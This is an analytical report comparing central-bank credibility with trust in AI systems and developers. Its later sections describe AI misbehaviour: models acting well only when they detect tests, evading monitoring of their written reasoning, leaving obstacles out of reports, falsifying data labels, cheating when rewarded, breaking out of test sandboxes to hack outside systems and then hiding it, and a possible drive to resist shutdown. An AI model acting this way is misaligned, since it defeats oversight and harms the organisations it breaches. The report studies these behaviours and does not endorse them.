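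The ruling did not decide whether the president may remove Cook, and a footnote left him free to try again, which he has done. Central Banking's *Trump renews push to sack Fed governor Lisa Cook* reports that a White House letter of 5 August gave her 21 days to respond. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports that in October Trump appointed a committee to investigate the allegations and ordered a closed hearing for 5 November. The White House later moved the hearing to 14 December. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reports that, according to her lawyer, she has no legal obligation to attend and won't take part unless the process changes. In late November 2026 she was still in office, and her lawsuit was back in the district court.

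### Law or expected costs

The president tried to fire Cook and then started a second attempt, so fear of the consequences is presumably not enough to protect the Federal Reserve. He may have expected the consequences to be small, or thought that a vacancy was worth them. He also says that he is acting because of Cook's alleged dishonesty, not interest rates. Whatever his reasons, it was a court order that stopped him, not the expected costs.

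The law has also caused a delay, and Cook still had her vote fifteen months after the first attempt to remove her. Anyone who signed a one-year wage agreement before the dispute has since been able to sign a new one with the dispute in mind. So even if the president eventually wins, the delay will have removed much of the surprise, as Persson and Tabellini's reply to McCallum requires.

But the statute's wording was not enough by itself. On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court struck down a law that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal without cause. AP's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports that presidents can now fire the heads of other independent agencies at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only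 current exception. The court distinguished the Federal Reserve by its role and by the history of American central banking.

The majority in that decision also considered expected costs, explaining that it did not want to "sow doubt" about one of the world's most important financial institutions. This suggests that the judges' view of what would happen without the Federal Reserve's independence helps protect it, much as Rogoff thought that reputation ultimately sustains even constitutions. The protection might be weaker if one justice in the majority took a different view. Congressional Research Service analysts also note that Congress could change the law by listing specific grounds for removal or by letting the president remove governors at will.

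The second national bank shows how an institution can fail at this last stage. The president appointed only five of its 25 directors, so he couldn't control it from inside. But President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill to renew its charter in 1832 and then easily won re-election. The bank's independence didn't protect it from a popular president who wanted to end it, and the country didn't have another central bank for about 80 years.

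Replacing one person may also do little to change policy. The committee that sets interest rates includes the heads of regional banks, whom the president doesn't appoint. AP reports that Trump had threatened to fire Jerome Powell, the previous chairman, if he didn't leave the board when his term as chairman ended in May 2026. Powell stayed on as a governor. Trump's choice as chairman, Kevin Warsh, then presided over an interest rate rise in September, although the president wanted lower rates. A government would have to replace several officials before it could count on a majority, which makes an override difficult.

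The dispute also shows why outsiders may find it hard to punish an override. Removing Cook would be a proper use of the law if she committed serious fraud and an attack on the bank's independence if the allegation is a pretext, but the public would see the same dismissal either way. Barro similarly worried that policymakers could use emergencies as an excuse for inflation. A fair hearing, which may be the most valuable thing the Supreme Court required, reduces the problem by producing evidence before the removal.

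Some evidence suggests that investors would react. *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), a German stock-market article, relays other outlets' reports that observers expect a weaker dollar and higher long-term interest rates if Trump removes Cook. It also relays that the investment firm TD Cowen put his chance of removing her at about 25%. These reports are third-hand and hard to check, but higher long-term rates would matter to a government with large debts because they would make new borrowing more expensive.

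Doubts about a central bank's survival can increase losses even if it survives. If an agent delivers 0.5% inflation, but people see a one in four chance that the government will override her and deliver 2%, they expect 0.875%. Wages are then too high for the inflation she delivers, and the loss for the year is 0.875 instead of 0.125. She can reduce that loss by convincing people that she will keep her job, or that others would continue her policy if she lost it, but resisting inflation isn't enough to convince them of either.

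## Whether an AI system or its developer has a reputation to lose

A central bank that breaks a promise will still exist under the same name the next year, when people set their wages again. An AI system may not, because its developer can retrain or replace it at any time. Many copies of it can also run at once. We therefore have to decide what people would stop trusting before we ask whether fear of losing that trust could restrain an AI system.

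Most current AI systems run on a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to produce text. Its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. People could attach a reputation to a single conversation, a model version (one set of weights), an agent that uses a model to carry out tasks over weeks or months, or the developer that trains the models and sells access to them.

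| Condition | Single conversation | Model version | Long-running agent | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | Until the user leaves | Until the developer replaces it | As long as its operator keeps the account | As long as the company exists |
| Concern for the future | Doubtful | Depends on training | Mainly its operator's | Future revenue, staff and regulation |
| Observable conduct | The user sees the answers | Scattered over many private conversations | Good if clients keep a shared record | Good for public releases, poor for internal use |
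| People can withdraw trust | Yes, but little is left to lose | Customers can switch models | Clients can go elsewhere | Customers, staff and governments can react |
| No known end | Short, though the end is often uncertain | Not if the developer announces a retirement date | The operator may plan the end | Usually |

A user who catches an AI system lying can leave, but the system loses little because the conversation was going to end soon anyway. The lie could do more damage to the reputation of the model version, since every copy has the same weights and news of the lie could reduce trust in all of them. That prospect can deter the system only if it cares about what happens to the other copies as well as its current task. If it does, the harm from one exposed lie could far outweigh the gain.

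Concern for the future is also the hardest condition to verify. A company loses revenue when its customers leave, but a model version has no revenue to lose. The prospect of losing users' trust can restrain a model only if training has led it to act as though its continued use mattered. Developers can't safely strengthen this tendency just to give the model a reason to protect its reputation, because a system that acts to protect its own future also has a reason to resist shutdown or retraining.

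### Replacement and large opportunities

Suppose an AI system would gain 1 by breaking a promise and then lose 1 in every later period because nobody trusted it. The gain and loss are in the same proportion as in the zero-inflation example, so permanent distrust sustains the promise if the discount factor q is at least 0.5. Now suppose the developer replaces the system each period with probability h, regardless of how it behaves. This lowers the effective discount factor to q(1 − h), just as an uncertain end lowers it in the inflation game. If q is 0.9, the effective discount factor falls below 0.5 once h exceeds about 0.44, and the system then breaks the promise even though people would never trust it again.

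The 44% limit applies to the chance of replacement in one period, which lasts as long as the system can benefit from a breach before people react. If the developer has a one-in-twelve chance of replacing a version each month, the chance that it does so within seven months is 46%. A version whose breach takes seven months to come to light is therefore past the limit.

Reputation may also fail to deter an unusually profitable breach. If one breach is worth G times the usual gain, and later opportunities return to their usual size, permanent distrust deters that breach only if G is at most q/(1 − q), which is 9 when q = 0.9. The possibility of replacement lowers this limit.

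| Chance of replacement each period | Largest gain deterred at q = 0.9 | Largest gain deterred if the system is perfectly patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 0.44 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Even a perfectly patient system with a one-in-ten chance of being replaced would take an opportunity worth ten times the usual one. An assistant that normally drafts emails could easily face one worth even more relative to its usual work if it gets access to a company's bank account.

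These limits are looser if the stakes keep growing, because trust then becomes more valuable too. If the value of trust grows by 5% per period, the limit at q = 0.9 with no replacement rises from 9 to about 17. The limits are also looser if the system gives weight to its successors, as a Federal Reserve chairman who cares about the country might. But a system loses nothing later from a breach that leaves people unable to respond. For example, if it could copy itself somewhere beyond its developer's control, it would lose nothing when people stopped trusting it.

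### How language models play repeated games

Researchers have mostly used the prisoner's dilemma to test whether language models behave as though later rounds matter. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had three OpenAI models play ten-round games against one another and against simple fixed strategies. They described the payoffs in words, labelled the options F and J, and showed each model the results of earlier rounds. GPT-4, the most capable of the three, never cooperated again after the other player defected once, even when that player cooperated in every later round.

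GPT-4 reacted more strongly to a breach than Duffy and Heinemann's student forecasters, who barely reacted, but its defection may not have been the strict punishment that Barro and Gordon's theory needs. The games had a known last round, so a player using backward induction would also defect throughout. In another version, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and cooperate afterwards, and GPT-4 defected in every round. That looks more like taking advantage of a cooperative partner than punishing a breach. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in the third round.

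Newer models differ widely in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the instructions gave the number of rounds. Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected |
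|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% | 93% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% | 78% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 3% | Under 3% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Affonso compares this to the reputation-building equilibrium that Kreps and colleagues described, and Gemini behaved much as Barro's opportunist would.

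Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, whereas people typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that training may have made cooperation an end in itself for such models, but adds that they may simply not apply backward induction. The fall from nearly 100% to 57% may also have little to do with the game being about to finish, because Claude rarely cooperated after an opponent defected, and some opponents followed fixed strategies that defect. If opponents had cooperated in about 59% of the ninth rounds, the rates at which Claude cooperated after cooperation and after defection would alone produce 57% in the tenth.

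The estimates for individual frontier models are imprecise because each model played only one trial per game and opponent, and only against fixed strategies. The points in these games also couldn't be exchanged for anything, so a model's willingness to give up two points in a text exercise does not show that it would give up something it was seriously pursuing.

Affonso's comparison of model versions is more troubling for a reputation attached to a brand. Cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's smaller models, and rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash among Google's. A company that came to trust one version as a negotiator could upgrade to the next and no longer have any basis for that trust.

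In *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests of ways to sustain cooperation, the chance of another round made no difference to how much these models cooperated when the same players met repeatedly. When players could instead see a co-player's past conduct, cooperation was lower than under simple repetition, and it was higher when the game was less likely to continue. If fear of losing trust drove the models, they should have cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. They did react to what they saw, defecting 80 to 100% of the time against a co-player that had just defected. They can evidently punish defection, but they don't seem to weigh the prospect of being punished as the theory requires.

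*SODE* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often calculated the payoff of a single round and defected on that basis, as a policymaker under discretion would, although this left them worse off over the whole game.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies a game in which agents decide whether to help a partner who may never return the favour. When the game had a fixed end and agents couldn't tell others about their partners, most models defected consistently, though GPT-4o Mini cooperated 23% of the time. Cooperation becomes a possible equilibrium if agents can gossip publicly and the game has no fixed end.

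The interpretation of such experiments can depend on small details, such as what the models were told. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89 to 95% through 15 rounds. Its first version treated this as a departure from backward induction because it assumed the models knew the latest point at which the game could end. The models had not been told this, so the revised version withdraws the comparison.

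### Identities that are cheap to replace

An agent that earns fees could have a more tangible reputation to lose, at least from its operator's point of view. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent whose business grows with both its average rating and the length of its record. Each period it can serve its clients honestly for a fee, or steal part of what they entrusted to it and start again. A better reputation increases both the future fees it would lose by stealing and the amount it could steal.

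Suppose an agent handles $100 per period, charges 5% and could take half. Stealing brings in $50 instead of $5, a gain of $45. If it could never work again, it would lose $5 in every later period, which at q = 0.9 is also worth $45 today, just enough to deter it. Now suppose it can open a new account and recover its full business after five empty periods. It then loses only about $18, so it does better by stealing. If a better reputation brought it $200 per period to handle, both the gain and the loss would double, and it would still do better by stealing.

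A deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals would help, but in this example it would have to be at least $27. Gatta and colleagues point out that tying up money makes honest work less profitable, which can weaken the agent's reason to stay honest or reduce its effort. Forfeiting a deposit is also an outside penalty, so an agent that stays honest because of it is partly bound.

Gatta and colleagues' main application is a set of standards for agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single organisation runs. One of these standards, ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, gives each agent a persistent identifier and provides registries where clients can leave feedback and others can attach evidence that the agent works as claimed. Nothing ties the identifier to a person or company that others could hold responsible, so an operator can abandon it after a theft and register another.

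So far, the records are also easy to fake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004 on three blockchains and found that most registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them. A single feedback record, costing between $0.0027 and $0.055, was enough to fabricate a reputation. The study found widespread manipulation through multiple false identities on all three blockchains. It recommends accepting feedback only from verifiable interactions and making ratings more expensive to influence as the sums at stake rise.

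Other proposals address different parts of the problem:

- *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Cairn, a shared log in which agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use, and which they check before using them again. It merges superficial variants of the same identifier so that ratings of one thing stay together.
- *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers generated by cryptography. It notes that a digital fingerprint of the weights can't distinguish two agents from the same release. Such a fingerprint would still help to show whether an operator had quietly changed the model.
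- *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents without assets could borrow against their reputation, with damage to it as the penalty for default. It would keep separate records for different kinds of work. A reputation that costs less than a cent to fabricate would obviously be poor collateral.

Clients could make old identities more valuable by distrusting every newcomer, but this would also shut out honest new agents. *AgentReputation* (2026), a framework for agents that write and review software, lists how to treat newcomers as an open problem.

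### Promises made to an AI system

People may also want an AI system to believe their promises. Suppose a developer offers a system a reward for admitting that it has been deceiving its users. Once the developer has the admission, giving the reward brings no further benefit. Like the students whose professor promised an exam, the system therefore has no reason to rely on the offer.

The developer might deliver a promised reward in order to keep its reputation with later systems. But those systems would need to know how it had treated earlier ones, and the developer chooses much of what they learn. It may also test systems with invented offers, so a system can't easily tell a real promise from a test. The systems would need a source of information that the developer doesn't control for reputation to work. An outside trustee who held the reward and decided when to release it would avoid some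 of this difficulty, but that is a form of delegation.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A developer meets the conditions better than its systems do. It keeps its name when it replaces a model, it has future revenue to protect, and it usually has no fixed end date. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has made safety a large part of its public identity, so it should have more to lose than most developers from breaking a safety promise.

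Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement that models had come close to some thresholds, but nobody could tell whether they had crossed them. It adds that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of protection for model weights was "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, because the overall risk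 depends on what all developers do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This looks much like time inconsistency. The pledge was easy to make in 2023 because the models it might have stopped didn't exist yet. By 2026, keeping it could have meant falling behind. But some of Anthropic's reasons concern things it learned after making the pledge, and changing a plan in response to new information isn't necessarily breaking a promise. Outsiders have trouble telling which has happened, as they do when a policymaker blames inflation on an emergency.

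The old pledge also had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think many people still took the pledge to be binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. One commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that a promise to delay "if needed" would be a strange way to say that the company would delay only if others did.

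Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively. The pledge had meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to others. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to think it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't honour. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

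In exchange, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding. The reports could make its conduct easier to observe, but Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he counts many abandoned commitments and treats the episode as a question of whether people can trust the company's word.

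Anthropic announced the change before reaching the higher levels, so it did not breach the pledge in secret. Advance notice protects wage-setters from surprise inflation, but it helps less here, since the announcement came too late for anyone who had already taken a job at Anthropic or defended the company in public because of the pledge.

### What the change cost Anthropic

Some people trusted Anthropic less afterwards, but its business results show no obvious penalty. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion. In November the company sold shares to the public for the first time, raising $81.3 billion according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Investors valued it at $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading. We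 can't tell from these figures how Anthropic would have done with the pledge in place, but they make it unlikely that customers or investors withdrew their trust on a large scale.

One reason may be that the people who relied on the pledge were mostly not the people who could punish its removal. With inflation, wage-setters both rely on the promise and can punish its breach. But many of Anthropic's customers want a better model soon, so they would have lost something from a pause. Those who most feared an unsafe model may never have bought anything from the company. Also, a customer who distrusts a developer gains no safety by leaving if its rivals promise less.

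Employees can do more, because developers compete for a limited number of researchers. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He criticized their safety practices in general, so one can't attribute his departure to the dropped pledge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to it with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown.

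On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a new promise that the company would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". This sounds close to what the company had given up nine months earlier. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that it won't slow down alone, and that the only part of Amodei's plan it will carry out by itself is letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The new promise also sets no threshold, so an observer who sees a release can't check whether Anthropic waited long enough, except by asking how confident it was.

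Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of its seven directors, might make the company keep its promises. NPR reports that the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders also agree. As with veto players in a government, requiring their agreement protects the trust little if they share an interest, and each founder holds shares worth more than $20 billion.

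### OpenAI's shelved model

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. OpenAI had also briefly paused training its most capable systems, and resumed after cutting off their internet access.

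OpenAI gave up two months of sales by withholding a finished model, whereas Anthropic had withdrawn a promise before it came due. OpenAI's caution was therefore expensive, even if it was partly for show. But OpenAI may have had motives other than reputation. In July a large number of AI agents had gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating several developers. A company would also hesitate to sell businesses a product that goes beyond its instructions. An opportunist with these worries would also have withheld the model, so the decision is weak evidence of OpenAI's type.

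It's unclear how far the delay solved the problem. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new release did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Since these comparisons are with GPT-6, the new release may still be an improvement on the shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing unflattering results that an outsider would have struggled to find.

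### The White House accord

Competition makes it hard for a developer to keep a promise alone, which is a reason for developers to make promises jointly. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems.

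The accord is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes it as lacking any formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that ignores it therefore risks mainly its reputation, both with the public and with an administration that can cause it trouble in other ways. The separate FTC investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices. If the agency could penalise a company for misleading claims about safety, an outside penalty would back those claims.

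For two months the accord had no deadlines, so nobody could have said that a company was late. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date.

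The public can compare the companies' conduct with these dates, but the dates cover only the easiest part of the promise. Hiring an auditor costs far less than delaying a valuable model after the auditor finds a fault. The audit reports go to the board committee, and unless the companies also publish them, outsiders will know that an auditor exists but not what it found.

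## What a clean record shows about an AI system

Someone who doubts a developer's promises can look at how its AI systems have behaved so far. Suppose a company has given a system 10,000 tasks and found no misconduct in any of them. If the system misbehaves at random at a fixed rate, each clean task is evidence that the rate is low. But the system may behave well only while someone is watching or little is at stake, in which case its record can stay clean as long as those conditions last.

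### Failures at a fixed rate

If a system fails at a fixed rate p, the chance that it completes n tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, so a record of n clean tasks gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 clean tasks, the limit is 0.03%.

That may be good enough for one office, but a chatbot that held 10 million conversations a day could fail 3,000 times a day without contradicting such a record. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million; the chance is about 10%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10 million, a developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure,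 and would have to check them well enough to notice any failure that occurred.

The rule also assumes that the tasks are independent and that future tasks will resemble them. Ten thousand variations of the same spreadsheet task are closer to one trial than to 10,000, and a record of answering questions is weak evidence of what a system would do with control of a company's servers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on that model, describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. An automated monitor raised no flags at its highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a wider plan the developer never intended. The rule of three puts the rate of such actions below about one in 18,000, but only for similar tasks and for plans the monitor would have noticed.

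### Systems that behave only when watched

Now suppose the company thinks two kinds of system are equally likely. A reliable system never misbehaves. A conditional system behaves well only while people are watching or the stakes are low, though it may slip now and then by misjudging the situation. If it slips with probability s in each observed task, then after n clean tasks the probability that the company has a conditional system is

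(1 − s)ⁿ / [1 + (1 − s)ⁿ]

| How often a conditional system slips | Probability of facing one after 10,000 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed to bring it down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | No number is enough |
| Once in 100,000 tasks | 48% | 294,000 |
| Once in 10,000 tasks | 27% | 29,000 |
| Once in 1,000 tasks | 0.005% | 2,900 |

A clean record over 10,000 tasks can settle whether an AI system is trustworthy or provide almost no evidence, depending on how often an untrustworthy system would slip. The company can't determine that rate from the record.

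A conditional system slips when it mistakes an observed task for an unobserved one and also misbehaves on it. Suppose it would misbehave in one unobserved task out of 100. If it mistakes one test in 1,000 for an unobserved task, it slips once in 100,000 tests. If it mistakes one test in ten, it slips once in 1,000. Making the tests 100 times as likely to be mistaken for unobserved tasks therefore exposes misbehavior about as well as running 100 times as many tests.

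The first row of the table matches the pooling phase of Barro's model, where seven clean years taught the public nothing.

### Where the comparison with central banks fails

The public in Barro's model cannot change what kind of policymaker it has, but developers shape their systems through training. A developer cannot tell from the record whether training has made a conditional system reliable or has only taught it not to slip in the situations the developer checks, which would lower s without fixing the underlying problem.

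Copying a model gives observers more evidence about how it behaves. A central banker faces a particular oil shock once, but a developer can put 1,000 copies of a model into the same emergency, change one detail and see what they do. The developer can also stage temptations that nobody would allow in real life. It can partly inspect the model's internal workings too, which the public can't do with a central banker.

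An AI system can also behave differently in different circumstances without planning to protect a reputation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible, so that cheating was rewarded. This model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to help with such requests. Its record in ordinary conversation would have looked clean, although it was not necessarily hiding anything.

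### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, mentions a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker says this increase looks like a result of training the model to be more capable. He attributes similar signs in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly to training meant to make it behave well. If both kinds of training have this effect, developers will find evaluation awareness hard to avoid.

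More recent models mention tests more often. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that with so much evaluation awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as reporting still more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

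Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) similarly reports that Anthropic's latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude. The two are versions of one underlying model. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. One exception to the trend is Beam, which mentioned tests about as often during most safety tests as in ordinary use, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

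Counting how often models mention being tested gives only a lower bound on how often they recognize a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that models which don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, yet don't obviously act as though they were unaware. It also cites a study that asked nine leading models to rate how test-like transcripts were. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model rated the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, and 95% of the time when the transcripts showed an AI agent at work.

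### How conduct changes under test

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model called out the evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time. Anthropic wrote that after noticing a test, the model "would generally behave unusually well".

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect in a small independent experiment. In an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, Fable 5.2 did so in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single environment. Still, an evaluator who included that line and ran ten trials would get a clean record almost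 half the time from a model that cheats in a third of runs without it.

Models can also behave worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test and in similar real cases from Codex, the company's programming tool. The test measured whether a model respected a warning that stopped it from proceeding. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though they mentioned being tested in 57 to 84% of test cases and 5 to 24% of real ones.

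The models' behaviour depended on what they thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect the warning, it did so 61% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it respected the warning only 23% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a malicious instruction. The test and real cases matched only approximately, but the result shows why one can't correct a test score by assuming that models always behave their best when tested.

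Other researchers have found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how readily 25 models comply with requests when they think they are being observed and when they don't. The difference exceeded 1% in only five models. Knecht and colleagues found that mentioning a test had a limited effect on what models then did. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

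### When tests predict behaviour in use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to make tests much harder for a model to recognise. They take real conversations between users and an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. They then count how often the new model misbehaves, for example by lying about having used a tool, and use that rate to predict how often it will misbehave after release.

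This removed most of the clues that a conversation was a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, so at most about 14%.

The forecasts were fairly good. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute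 most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulation and the live system.

A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each model would misbehave as often as the one before it, did about as well as the simulation overall and was more accurate in 9 of the 20 categories. The simulation did better mainly where behaviour had changed. For common, minor misconduct, one version's record therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to the next, and a better one than the differences between successive models in Affonso's cooperation games would suggest.

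Traditional tests can be informative too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better on the test of respecting warnings also tended to do better in real use, even though all of them did worse in the test than in real use. A buyer choosing between two models could use their test ranking and ignore the percentages.

These results concern misconduct common enough to measure, and most of it looks like haste or carelessness. They would not reveal a system that was waiting for a rare opportunity. Realistic simulations are also becoming easier to recognise. In OpenAI's coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.8% in the original conversations. Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in tasks where neither model mentioned a test, so recognising tests doesn't obviously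 explain its better conduct.

### What earlier records missed in 2026

*OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly secure setting broke out, hacked into Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. At the end of that month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model had also accessed an Australian health system's database.

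Anyone who looked up Anthropic's models in June would have found no sign of those breaches. A clean record may just mean that nobody has noticed a failure yet, or that the people who noticed haven't published it.

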